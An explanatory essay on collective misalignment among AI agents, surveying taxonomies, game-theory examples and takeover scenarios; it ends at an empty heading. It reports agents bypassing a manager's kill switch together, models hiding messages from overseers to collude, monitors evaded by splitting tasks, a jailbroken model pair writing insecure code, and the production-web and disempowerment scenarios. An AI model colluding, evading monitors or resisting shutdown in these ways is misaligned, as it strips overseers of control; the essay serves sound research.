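# Collective misalignment: how individually aligned AI agents can produce harm together

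## What the failures are and how risk reports classify them

Collective misalignment occurs when several AI agents each do what the people behind them want but together produce a harmful outcome. An AI agent is a system that acts towards a goal on someone's behalf with little step-by-step direction. It might adjust a shop's prices overnight, trade shares, or negotiate a delivery date with a supplier's agent. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. An agent is individually aligned if it does what its principal intends, even if that is to commit fraud.

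The pattern is older than AI. Every fisherman has a reason to take one more boatload from a lake that all of them will need next year, and every driver who takes a short cut helps to clog it. AI agents add numbers and speed, because a firm can cheaply copy an agent thousands of times and the copies can act faster than any person can watch. Agents from different firms also often run on the same few underlying models, so they may make the same mistake at the same time. Researchers disagree over whether "misalignment" is the right word for a group. A more neutral term is "collective failure", meaning a harmful outcome that comes from the interaction of several agents rather than from one of them alone.

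### Two sellers and their customers

Two sellers offer the same product. Each chooses a high or low price once, without knowing the other's choice. The table shows each seller's profit.

| | B charges high | B charges low |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges high** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 2, B earns 15 |
| **A charges low** | A earns 15, B earns 2 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

If seller B charges the high price, seller A earns 10 by matching it and 15 by undercutting. If B charges the low price, A earns 2 by staying high and 6 by also going low. The low price is better for A either way, by 5 or by 4, and the table is symmetrical, so the same is true for B. Both therefore charge the low price and earn 6 each. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no participant can gain by changing only its own strategy. A seller that switched to the high price alone would earn 2 instead of 6. Two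 high prices are not an equilibrium, because either seller could earn 15 instead of 10 by undercutting the other.

Now suppose each seller lets an AI agent choose the price and tells it to earn as much as possible. Each agent picks the low price, and neither has made a mistake or disobeyed anyone. Yet the two sellers together earn 12 when they could have earned 20.

The customers, meanwhile, pay less. Their gain is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. (Economists often classify effects that work through prices separately, as "pecuniary" externalities, because the buyers' gain is the sellers' loss.) If the two agents had settled on the high price, the principals would be content and the customers would pay more. In a single round nothing keeps the agents at that price, but over many rounds the threat of retaliation can.

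The same payoffs could also describe two fishing boats on a lake, with a small catch in place of the high price and a large catch in place of the low one. Each boat does better with the large catch whatever the other does, so both take it and end up with 6 each on a depleted lake, and no one else benefits for long. Most people would call this a failure and the price war healthy competition, although the payoffs are identical. Whether an outcome is a failure depends on whose interests count, which can't be determined from the agents' payoffs alone.

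### Three questions for every case

It helps to ask the same three questions about any reported case. Did each agent do what its principal wanted? Would one agent alone have caused the harm? Who bears the harm?

If an agent did not do what its principal wanted, the failure may be an ordinary fault in that one system, even though other agents were present. Whether an agent did what its principal wanted is often harder to judge than it looks, because principals seldom spell out everything they want. A shopkeeper who tells an agent to maximise profit may also want it to obey the law and avoid a price war, so the agent can follow the instruction without doing what the shopkeeper intended.

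Asking whether one agent alone would cause the same harm excludes harms that only look collective. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly, and after each rewrite they tested how well the model could answer ten factual questions about the original article. Accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The experiment represents a network of agents that pass text along, but one model did all the rewriting. A single agent that revised the same article eight times would presumably do the same damage, since the damage depends on the number of rewrites.

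An experiment by Jones and colleagues (2024), which Hammond and colleagues also describe, does depend on combining two models. Individual models asked to generate code with security holes succeeded less than 3% of the time. When the researchers split the work between Claude 3 Opus, a capable model with strict safeguards, and a weaker Llama 2 model whose safeguards they had broken, the pair succeeded 43% of the time. But a real attacker who did this would be a principal who wanted the harm, so it would be misuse of a group, which is a different problem from a group failing the people who set it up.

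The harm may fall on the principals themselves, as with the sellers who earn 6, or on outsiders, as with customers who face two high prices. A remedy that helps one group can hurt the other.

### Sorting failures by the agents' goals

Much of the later literature starts from the classification by Hammond and colleagues, in a report published in February 2025 by the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research-funding charity. It sorts failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how the agents' goals relate to one another. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) calls the report perhaps the most comprehensive review of risks in multi-agent AI.

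Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that share one goal, when people want them to cooperate. Conflict is the same failure among agents with different goals. Collusion is cooperation between agents that people do not want. There is no category for agents whose goals are completely opposed, because every gain for one is a loss for another and they cannot benefit from cooperating.

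In this scheme, agents share a goal only if they rank all outcomes in the same order. Members of a relay team who win or lose together share a goal, but two runners who both want the gold medal do not. To show that agents can miscoordinate even when they share a goal, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on what they describe as the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. In simulated road scenes, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 40 for two copies without this training. Each specialised model followed its own rule correctly and would not have blocked the road alone, but together they would harm whoever was waiting for the ambulance.

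In settings where agents' interests partly agree and partly clash, the technical definition of conflict is any outcome where at least one agent could do better without another doing worse. Economists call this an outcome off the Pareto frontier. Examples include wars, lawsuits and an AI assistant booking a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. In GovSim, a simulation by Piatti and colleagues (2024), language-model agents fished a shared lake, grazed a common pasture or managed industrial pollution. The best of 15 models sustained the shared resource in only 54% of runs.

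By this definition, the two sellers who earn 6 each are in conflict, since both could have earned 10. But if the customers also count as parties, the same outcome is on the frontier, because higher prices would leave the customers worse off.

In collusion, agents cooperate successfully but harm someone else. The standard example is rivals keeping prices above the competitive level. The everyday meaning of the word includes secrecy and usually intent, but Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion simply as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, since it may make little sense to ascribe intent to a simple trading program. Collusion can also occur outside markets. Several AI safety proposals have one system check another's work, and the check is of little use if the two cooperate. Motwani and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could hide messages in innocent-looking text from an equally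 capable overseer, a skill that would help them collude. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%. The researchers had told the models to hide the messages, so these figures measure ability and provide little evidence about inclination.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another, except where agents have no time or no channel to talk. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, which more capable agents may make worse. *Institutional AI* (2026) uses this contrast to separate the failures by remedy. It calls miscoordination a "proper failure", in which agents miss their own objectives, and says that common standards and better error handling can reduce it. It attributes conflict and collusion to the nature of agents that maximise utility, and argues that under certain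 conditions such agents will "inevitably gravitate toward misaligned behaviors" that benefit them, whatever their safety training.

Cooperation does not seem to break down inevitably among language models. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) put populations of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini agents through the same repeated dilemma, in which later generations could inherit successful strategies. Claude populations cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout, GPT-4 populations began near 70% and declined, and Gemini populations often fell below 60%. The incentives were the same, so differences between the models affected how much they cooperated.

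### Seven ways in which the failures come about

Alongside the three modes stand seven risk factors, mechanisms that can lead to a failure largely regardless of the agents' exact goals.

Information asymmetries arise when one agent knows something that another does not. If the owner of a good used car cannot prove its condition and the buyer will not take the owner's word, they miss a sale that would have suited both. Bargaining agents can miss deals in the same way. Network effects depend on how the agents are connected. A small change in one agent or link can alter the behaviour of the whole network, errors can spread through it, and a flaw in one popular model can appear in every agent that runs on it. Selection pressures work more slowly. Training, and later the choices of developers and customers, favour some traits over others. An agent rewarded for beating its rivals may become more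 aggressive than one rewarded only for doing well.

Destabilising dynamics arise when agents keep adapting to one another. Q-learning, a standard method by which a program learns from rewards, finds the best course of action under modest conditions when one agent learns alone. In a setting with mixed interests, several agents using it can keep reacting to one another's changes and never settle. Commitment problems arise when agents cannot bind themselves to a promise and so lose deals that would benefit both sides. The ability to make binding commitments also carries risks, because agents can use it to make threats credible or can lock in a mistake. Hammond and colleagues give the example of Perimeter, the Soviet system for guaranteeing a nuclear launch even if the leadership were out of action.

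Emergent agency occurs when a group develops goals or capabilities that no member has, much as a termite colony builds a mound that a single termite could not. Multi-agent security concerns attacks that become possible, or easier, because many agents interact. In one study that Hammond and colleagues cite, a single doctored image spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents, and the number of steps required grew only logarithmically with the network's size.

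The factors are meant to overlap. A conflict may begin because one side lacks information, escalate because each side reacts to the other, and continue because neither can make a promise that the other believes. In February 2025, most of these dynamics had not yet emerged, according to *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement accompanying the publication.

### Where the boundaries are soft

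The test of whether people want agents to cooperate does not specify which people. Hammond and colleagues write of settings where "we" do not want agents to cooperate, and give markets as the example. Customers and competition authorities would agree, but sellers would not. The law has a fairly settled answer for cooperation on prices, but for the agents of two armies, or of two employers hiring in the same town, the answer depends a good deal on who is asked.

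The three modes, miscoordination, conflict and collusion, are also not a complete list of failures. The report has a grid that matches 13 case studies with modes and risk factors, and five of the case studies have no mode. One of the five is the flash crash of May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Hammond and colleagues note that some failures come from agents' incompetence or vulnerability rather than the competent pursuit of goals, and they discuss these under the risk factors.

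Emergent agency is the least settled of the factors. Hammond and colleagues call the discussion of it quite speculative and know of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, but they list two case studies under it in their grid. One is the pair of models that wrote insecure code, which they elsewhere give as an example of abilities that merely add up.

Hammond and colleagues leave alignment itself out of scope because the problem arises in much the same way with a single system. But they argue that aligning each agent is not enough, since capable, aligned agents with arbitrarily similar objectives may still produce arbitrarily disastrous outcomes. The case studies do little to test this claim because they seldom establish whether each agent served its principal. The fishing agents in GovSim, for instance, acted for no real principal, so the collapse of the lake's fish stock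 is poor evidence that aligned agents fail together. Hammond and colleagues call a system aligned if it acts on its principal's values and preferences, while other writers also require that what the system does is good. Under the second definition, two agents that overcharge the public are not aligned, even if each serves its principal.

### Sorting by feedback

Risks can also be classified by how a system affects its own parts. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Berlin, does this using a typology of emergence that Fromm published in 2005. It defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that nobody can deduce from its components taken individually.

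Simple emergence involves no feedback from the whole to the parts, as in a mechanical watch or waves on water. Darius and colleagues set it aside as irrelevant to interacting intelligent agents. In weak emergence, the parts and the whole shape each other. The system tends to settle if some of the feedback reinforces a change and some dampens it, but it can run out of control if all the feedback pushes one way, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Language models that learn from web pages illustrate both outcomes. Quality can hold while people correct the models' errors before the text returns to the web, but errors compound if the next generation trains on uncorrected output.

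Multiple emergence combines many such loops, for example a fast one that reinforces and a slow one that corrects. A rumour that excites a group on social media spreads immediately, while the correction arrives later and may never reach the group. Strong emergence is the appearance of entirely new kinds of system, such as life or culture. Darius and colleagues see no current example of it among AI agents.

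The study's final list, which is not taken from the typology, has 17 risks in seven groups: poor communication, early errors that become fixed, slow convergence on a bad state, agents that leave, harmful coalitions, shared resources, and the combination of simple risks into complex ones. The group on harmful coalitions includes tacit collusion and echo chambers. The risk closest to the subject of this report is "strategic misalignment", in which each agent adapts rationally to a system and thereby strengthens the behaviour it adapts to. In the study's welfare scenario, people the authorities have marked as high-risk apply for fewer benefits to avoid scrutiny. The administration's software treats the drop in applications as a drop in need, and budgets shrink.

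Another entry, "lack of system-level safety", covers unsafe behaviour by a system whose agents are each safe. Darius and colleagues support it with experiments by Erisken and colleagues (2025), who found that adding up the results of individual language models did not predict how a group of them would behave. This shows that group behaviour is hard to predict, but it doesn't show that safe agents cause harm together. Darius and colleagues' two long scenarios, on electricity grids and on welfare, are also projections. The welfare scenario draws on real scandals, including the Dutch risk-scoring system SyRI and Australia's Robodebt scheme, but those involved automated decisions by the state, not populations of interacting agents.

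Each classification mostly covers what the other misses. The two sellers who choose a price once have goals, a Nash equilibrium and a loss, but the market never affects them in return, so a classification by feedback can't include them unless they meet again. Hammond and colleagues can place a runaway market only under risk factors, but it is an obvious case of one-way feedback. However, knowing the type of feedback isn't enough to judge whether the result is good or bad. For multiple emergence, Darius and colleagues say this must be judged from the standpoint of the whole system of people and machines, which again raises the question of whose interests count. They also acknowledge that they have not covered all domains, found general patterns behind the risks, given their diagrams a formal meaning, or said how to prevent the risks.

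### Interaction in broader lists of AI risk

Broader lists of AI risks define some of the same terms differently. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) defines collusion as agents coordinating to get around safety constraints that apply to each of them. Two pricing agents that drift to a high price break no such constraint, so they would have to go under "emergent harmful behavior", which covers behavior that no individual agent's design intends. The paper gives cascading failures and information leaks between agents separate entries, although Hammond and colleagues would count both as mechanisms. Anyone comparing counts of "collusion" across studies therefore has to check how each study defines it.

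Official guidance has also begun to mention the subject. The companion report on agents in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists "Multi-Agent Stability" under testing and deployment, as one of ten principles for managing risk.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, covers general-purpose AI as a whole. It groups emerging risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. These categories are based on intent, faults and scale rather than interaction, so they do not by themselves show where a collective failure of aligned agents belongs. Such a failure is not malicious use if nobody meant any harm. If every agent worked as intended, it is a malfunction only if the whole group counts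 as the system. Systemic risks, meaning broad harm to society from widespread deployment, would include thousands of pricing agents that keep prices high across a national market, but probably not two agents that ruin a single supply contract between two firms.

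## The view that a group of aligned agents can be misaligned

A property composes if a group has it whenever every member has it. Being made of steel composes, but being cheap doesn't, since a machine with only cheap parts may still be expensive. Researchers who think a group of AI agents can be misaligned in its own right believe that alignment, like cheapness, doesn't compose. In their view, someone who has made each agent safe still has to check the group.

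The claim is only that a group of aligned agents is not always aligned, so one example is enough to prove it. The two fishing boats that each take the larger catch may be such an example. It is harder to say how bad the results can get, or whether "misaligned" is a sensible word for a group that may not want anything.

### Alignment at each level

Großmann (2026) makes the most general version of the argument in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. He supposes that developers have made a single AI system meet an agreed specification. Once deployed, the system interacts with other systems, and together they may do things that no specification covered. Even if the developers then align the group, it still has to deal with customers, courts and governments, all of which change their behaviour in response to it, so the same problem arises at the next level. Großmann concludes that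 people have to re-establish alignment at each level of organisation. He argues that if a group needs its own test of alignment, the guarantee given for its members did not carry over to the group.

One of his examples concerns the step from a system to its surroundings. Ensign and colleagues (2018) studied software that sends police to areas with high recorded crime. Police record more crime where they patrol more, so the software sends still more patrols there. This feedback loop can keep growing even if the police accurately record crime wherever they go. No other agent is involved, so the example supports the general claim about levels but isn't evidence about groups of agents.

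Großmann relies on recent experiments to extend the argument from agents to groups. Shen and colleagues (2026) used models trained on the ethical principles in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Organisations of several agents met business goals more effectively than single agents but followed the principles less well. Nakamura and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared cooperative objective and found that private communication could lead them to pursue conflicting goals, though agents that discussed colluding did not always do so. Bajaj and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the order in which agents interacted substantially changed the group's decisions. Another study found that conformity can push a population away from its members' own default position.

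Großmann admits that these studies use different notions of alignment, and that none establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. This is a serious gap, because the models in the experiment by Shen and colleagues may have had a weakness all along that working in an organisation merely exposed. The experiments do support the narrower claim that safety training and shared objectives do not guarantee good behaviour by a group.

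Großmann also warns against inferring misalignment from a bad outcome. If an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, the system would have served its users' intentions at the time, whatever harm Transformers later did. By the same reasoning, a group is misaligned only relative to a target that someone set for it beforehand. Shen and colleagues meet this condition because they judged single agents and organisations by the same principles. Rival firms' pricing agents usually have no common target, and competition law is the closest thing to one.

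### Agents that defer alone but not together

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that agents that are corrigible on their own can lose this safety property as a group.

The argument starts from a model of a single agent in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017). The agent can act, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. If it is unsure whether its action would help, it has a reason to wait, because the person will probably approve a useful action and stop a harmful one. It has less reason to wait if it is confident or if the person is prone to error.

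Suppose the agent's belief about the value of its action follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The person knows the true value, u, and approves with probability e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1), where a larger β means more errors. With β = 1, the person approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth −1 about 27% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues show that the agent is willing to wait exactly when μ lies between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). If σ and β are both 1, the limits are −0.5 and 0.5. The agent acts without asking if μ is above the upper limit and switches itself off if μ is below the lower one.

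Now suppose a firm has one marketing manager and two advertising campaigns, each run by an agent. An agent can bypass the manager's kill switch and launch its campaign, wait for the manager's decision, or scrap the campaign. Both agents care about the firm's actual profit, but they disagree about the facts. Each expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, with σ = 1 in both cases. If both campaigns run, they split one budget, and the firm gets 40% of what campaign 1 would have earned alone plus 60% of what campaign 2 would have earned alone. The table gives the profit each agent expects, with agent 1's estimate first.

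| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other campaign is off, each agent prefers to wait, since it expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching. Both are therefore individually corrigible. But if both plan to wait, agent 1 expects 0.39 and could expect 0.41 by launching. If it launches, agent 2 does better by launching too, with 0.10 instead of 0.03. Agent 1 then expects to lose 0.10, but it would expect to lose 0.18 if it went back to waiting. Both agents end up bypassing the manager, and this is the only Nash equilibrium in which neither agent randomizes. By their own estimates, both would have done better if both had waited.

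Waiting allows the manager to run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. Launching rules this out. The effect also appears in the formula. Once campaign 2 is running, agent 1's decision depends on how much campaign 1 would add, which is 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' profits. Agent 1 expects this to be 0.384, with a variance of 0.32 instead of 1. Because agent 1 is much surer of what its campaign would add than it was of the campaign's own profit, it has less reason to ask, and the limit for waiting drops from 0.5 to 0.16.

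If the campaigns had separate budgets and their profits simply added up, both agents would wait. Agent 1's choice would not affect campaign 2's earnings, so agent 1 could ignore them when deciding whether to launch. Agrawal and colleagues prove that under this condition, any number of individually corrigible agents are also corrigible as a group. This can fail with even small departures from the condition. For example, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own action will wait, but if acting together brings a fixed bonus of 0.15, its expected contribution rises to 0.55 and it acts. Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure for many other ways of combining two actions, but the published plots cover only the 40/60 split.

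The proof depends on the manager making mistakes. If the manager always picked the best option, waiting could never be worse than launching, since it would only give the manager more options. The proof also assumes that the agents choose at the same moment, cannot talk, keep their beliefs fixed even though each knows that the other disagrees, and defer only when they expect a better outcome from deferring. The theorem does not apply to an agent built never to touch the kill switch, because that agent would wait whatever the other agent did.

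All the agents in the model serve one firm, but most of the collective failures people fear involve several principals. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues give an example with two nations whose AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. Each system gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting is stable, because a system that switched to acting would get 4 instead of 6. Both acting is also stable, because a system that switched to waiting would get 2 instead of 3. The pair counts as incorrigible because the bad equilibrium exists. This is a weaker finding than in the advertising case, where the bad equilibrium is the only one. Each nation's fear that the other will act first could lead both to act.

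Monitoring may have the same problem as corrigibility. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) says that it does, because a monitor that reads each agent's work separately can miss a harmful task that someone has split into innocent-looking pieces.

### Alignment as a social process

Real agents meet repeatedly, learn from one another and adapt. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) concludes that alignment in a group is a continuing social process that training can't settle once and for all. An agent has to work with the others on the task, follow its user's preferences and respect broader human values, and these demands can conflict.

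Carichon and colleagues give the example of four agents arranging medical aid after an earthquake on behalf of an aid organisation, two governments and a logistics company. All four principals want the aid to arrive, but the aid organisation wants to supply people by need, each government wants to put its own citizens first, and the company wants to keep costs down. The agents might settle on a plan that every principal can accept but that leaves the worst-hit people until last. Carichon and colleagues also worry that agents will conform too readily or defer to a dominant member, and that this will become more common as developers reward agents for collaborating. Their evidence for such group effects comes largely from research on people, and they call for simulations and benchmarks to test for these effects in AI.

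Carichon and colleagues propose a standard called "holistic alignment", which an agent meets only if it works with the other agents' objectives, respects the variety of users' preferences and values, and ensures human well-being. An agent cannot ensure human well-being while its group does serious harm, so a group of agents that all meet the standard is aligned by definition. But this makes each agent responsible for an outcome that depends on others. They accept that there may be no solution that suits everyone, and suggest choosing among compromises in which no party can gain without another losing.

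### The production web

The catastrophic version of the view predates today's language-model agents. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person, company or system is the cause. His main story concerns a "production web" of automated companies.

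The scenario begins with software that studies a company's cash flow and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can hand over nearly all their work to it, and companies that refuse fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate fastest and trade more and more with one another. Builders, utilities, suppliers of materials and robot-run factories form a network that needs nothing from companies outside it. One company in the network develops software that can write software, including upgrades to the management tool. Within a few years, machines have replaced almost all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

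For a long time people benefit, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But the companies switch to digital currencies because banks run by people are too slow, and regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Even board members cannot tell whether their companies still serve anyone. A lawsuit would fail, because courts judge competition cases by whether consumers are worse off, and consumers appear to be better off. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies' facilities and cannot shut them down. The companies no longer need to please people, and production eventually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to live.

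Critch then changes the details of the story, but the ending stays the same. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports. But some countries adopt looser rules, attract the companies and grow faster, and the stricter countries either follow or lose importance. Critch calls the pattern these stories share a "robust agent-agnostic process". It is robust because it continues after a disturbance, and agent-agnostic because it matters little who carries out which step.

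A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If something distracts one person, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. People at the front and back can also swap places without changing the group's destination. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, commented as tkgilbert that it covers cases where roles, such as producer and consumer, explain more than the particular firms that fill them.

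According to Critch, a control loop keeps such a process going by correcting departures from the usual course. In the production web, this loop is competition, because any company that keeps people in charge loses business to one that doesn't. Critch therefore doubts that aligning or shutting down one particular system or company would be enough. He wants companies to face less competitive pressure and deal with each other more cooperatively, and he wants agents to have strong preferences against pushing people aside. He thinks both changes are arguably necessary.

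The agents in this story may not be aligned to begin with. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are opaque parameters, tuned in training to yield productive business practices, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that the systems are simply misaligned with their owners. Critch defended the story by describing an automated chief executive that regularly consults its board. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to consult it less, even if the executive warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would like all companies to slow down, but a company that did so alone would lose out to the others.

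Each change follows an instruction, so in a narrow sense the executive does what its principal wants even as the principal loses control. Critch calls the executive highly but not perfectly aligned, so his story is better evidence that competition can erode alignment than that perfectly aligned agents can cause a catastrophe together.

### Disempowerment without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from companies to other large social systems, including culture and the state. They argue that these systems have served human interests partly because they could not run without people. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content, and a company that needs workers has to pay them. Once AI can do the work, people may still vote and shop, but they lose the influence that came from being needed. Losses in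 one area can also cause losses in another, for example when economic power buys political influence. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Current trends and incentives could be enough to cause it, even without a sudden breakthrough or openly hostile AI.

*Gradual Disempowerment* has influenced how researchers classify AI risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) categorizes gradual loss of control as unintentional and multi-agent, with no single defining event. In the main pathway, AI displaces human workers until people cannot afford basic necessities. The paper concludes that much of the protection has to come downstream, from managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people's needs are met.

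That pathway would give people more warning than the production web. Mass unemployment would be obvious early on, while people could still vote and protest. In Critch's story, life gets easier almost until the end. That makes the process harder to stop, and it makes the story harder to test, since a harmless boom would look the same for years.

A later critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), examines the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues together with one by Kasirzadeh (2025). It points out that gradual accounts assume, openly or not, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. This assumption needs its own argument, because advanced AI depends on chip factories, electricity and investment, and a society whose institutions are failing might not keep these going. Critch's story partly avoids the problem because the production web eventually supplies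 itself, but it must first reach that point in an economy that people run.

### What the catastrophe depends on

Critch's versions allow a rough test of his premises. People lose control if regulators fall behind, and they still lose it if regulators keep up, because countries compete for the companies. Without competition between companies or countries, a board could keep holding its meetings without being punished for it.

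Competition matters less to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which depends more on the premise that institutions serve people because they need them. A government without rivals might still replace its officials and soldiers with AI because AI is cheaper or more obedient, and it would then need its citizens less. The premise is plausible but probably incomplete, since pensioners in many countries keep their income and rights without working. Legal ownership and the vote might protect people in the same way, as long as those who enforce the law still answer to them.

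Speed matters mainly because it affects whether people can intervene. Critch has a fast version of the production web, in which automated trading organisations dominate the economy within about a year, but he also describes a slower war in which each side reluctantly builds more and more autonomous weapons for as long as anyone is left. He thinks extinction may be more likely in a fast war because people have fewer chances to stop it. But the faster rivals move, the further a side falls behind each time it pauses for human approval. Human approval may also not help if people rely on the machines for information. In Critch's "flash war", two countries threaten total retaliation against any attack, and a faulty detection system reports one. The outcome is the same whether software retaliates or people do so because of the false report.

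### A goal or only a tendency

None of these arguments requires the group to have a goal. In the advertising example, neither agent wants to escape the manager's control, and the model doesn't give the pair a goal of its own. Both launching is the only combination of choices that neither agent would change on its own. Critch mentions that one could define some agents as processes running on other agents, but he advises against treating the processes in his stories as agents. His argument only requires that they have a stable tendency to cause harm.

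Anderson leaves both possibilities open for a real case, the attack on the AI company Hugging Face by a large number of OpenAI agents in July 2026. Contact with the swarm may have made each agent behave worse, or one could treat the swarm itself as an agent that was less aligned than its members. The difference matters in practice because a group that has a goal will likely look for another way to reach it when blocked, while a tendency should fade once the incentives behind it change. In the production web, individual companies might lobby against any limit on competition, but their own goals would be enough to motivate that.

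Alignment normally compares what a system pursues with what people want, so the word "misaligned" is less precise for a group that pursues no goal. It then means only that the group reliably produces something people do not want, which is also true of a road network that jams every morning. The word is easier to defend for a team of agents that one company has deployed for a stated purpose than for a whole economy, which has no stated purpose. The team can fall short of its purpose even when each agent follows its instructions.

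Experiments can test whether a tendency persists regardless of who takes part. In Vallinder and Hughes's repeated dilemma, populations of Claude agents cooperated far more than populations of Gemini agents, so the choice of model mattered a good deal. Critch could reply that the populations did not compete with one another, and that a market would favour whichever agents won the most business. But a population that cooperates earns more in such a dilemma than one that does not, so competition between whole groups might favour the cooperative ones.

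## The view that these are coordination failures, not misalignment

Someone can accept that a group of well-behaved agents may do serious harm and still object to calling the group misaligned. On this view, misalignment is a gap between what one AI system does and what someone set it up to do. If every agent does its job and the result is still bad, the fault lies in how the jobs fit together or in the rules the agents work under.

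Economists call it a coordination failure when each party makes a sensible choice but the combined result is one they would all have avoided by deciding together. The term fits the two fishing boats that deplete their lake. It fits less well when two sellers' agents keep prices high, because they are coordinating successfully at their customers' expense. But the view doesn't depend on the term, only on the claim that the harm comes from interaction and incentives rather than from a fault in any one system.

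One reason to keep the meaning of "misalignment" narrow is that different problems need different work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, sorts risks by what would reduce them. In misuse, a user deliberately uses the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, where "knowingly" is broad enough to include a bias the model picked up in training. In a mistake, the system does not know that its action will cause harm. Structural risks come from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

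The narrow meaning of "misaligned" also lets researchers describe a trade-off between reducing misalignment and preventing misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that future AI agents with general intelligence pose catastrophic risks if they are misaligned, but that aligned ones create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. It also argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse. If "misaligned" covered every system that contributes to harm, a misused system would be misaligned by definition, and researchers couldn't say that better alignment had made misuse easier.

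### Incentives as a cause of harm

The idea of structural risk comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). At the time, people mostly divided the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm, when a system behaves in an unintended way or a person abuses it. They gave the example of the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent interpretation this helped to turn defensive decisions into a general war. The trains ran as intended and nobody had to misuse them, though historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

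People who study accidents ask whether a more careful engineer would have prevented the harm, and those who study misuse ask whether a less malicious user would have. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many situations, changing any one person's behavior would leave the risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

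AI can add to the pressures that lead people to cause harm. If it helps one state find another's hidden missiles, the second state has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI takes part in the fighting. Existing pressures also affect how people build AI. In Uber's fatal self-driving crash in 2018, the car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision. But engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an overly sensitive one would make the car compare badly with competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. More capable engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressure.

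Zwetsloot and Dafoe present structure as a third perspective on AI risk, alongside misuse and accidents, which is a weaker claim than calling structural risks a separate category. The Uber crash, for example, was an accident with structural causes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, concludes that if structure is only a perspective, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, because you can look for bad incentives behind any risk. Her co-author later wrote in the comments that harm often comes from a mixture of malice, incompetence and incentives, and that sorting cases by their main cause is mostly confusing. So calling a harm a coordination failure doesn't show that every agent involved was working properly.

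### One person and one system, or many of each

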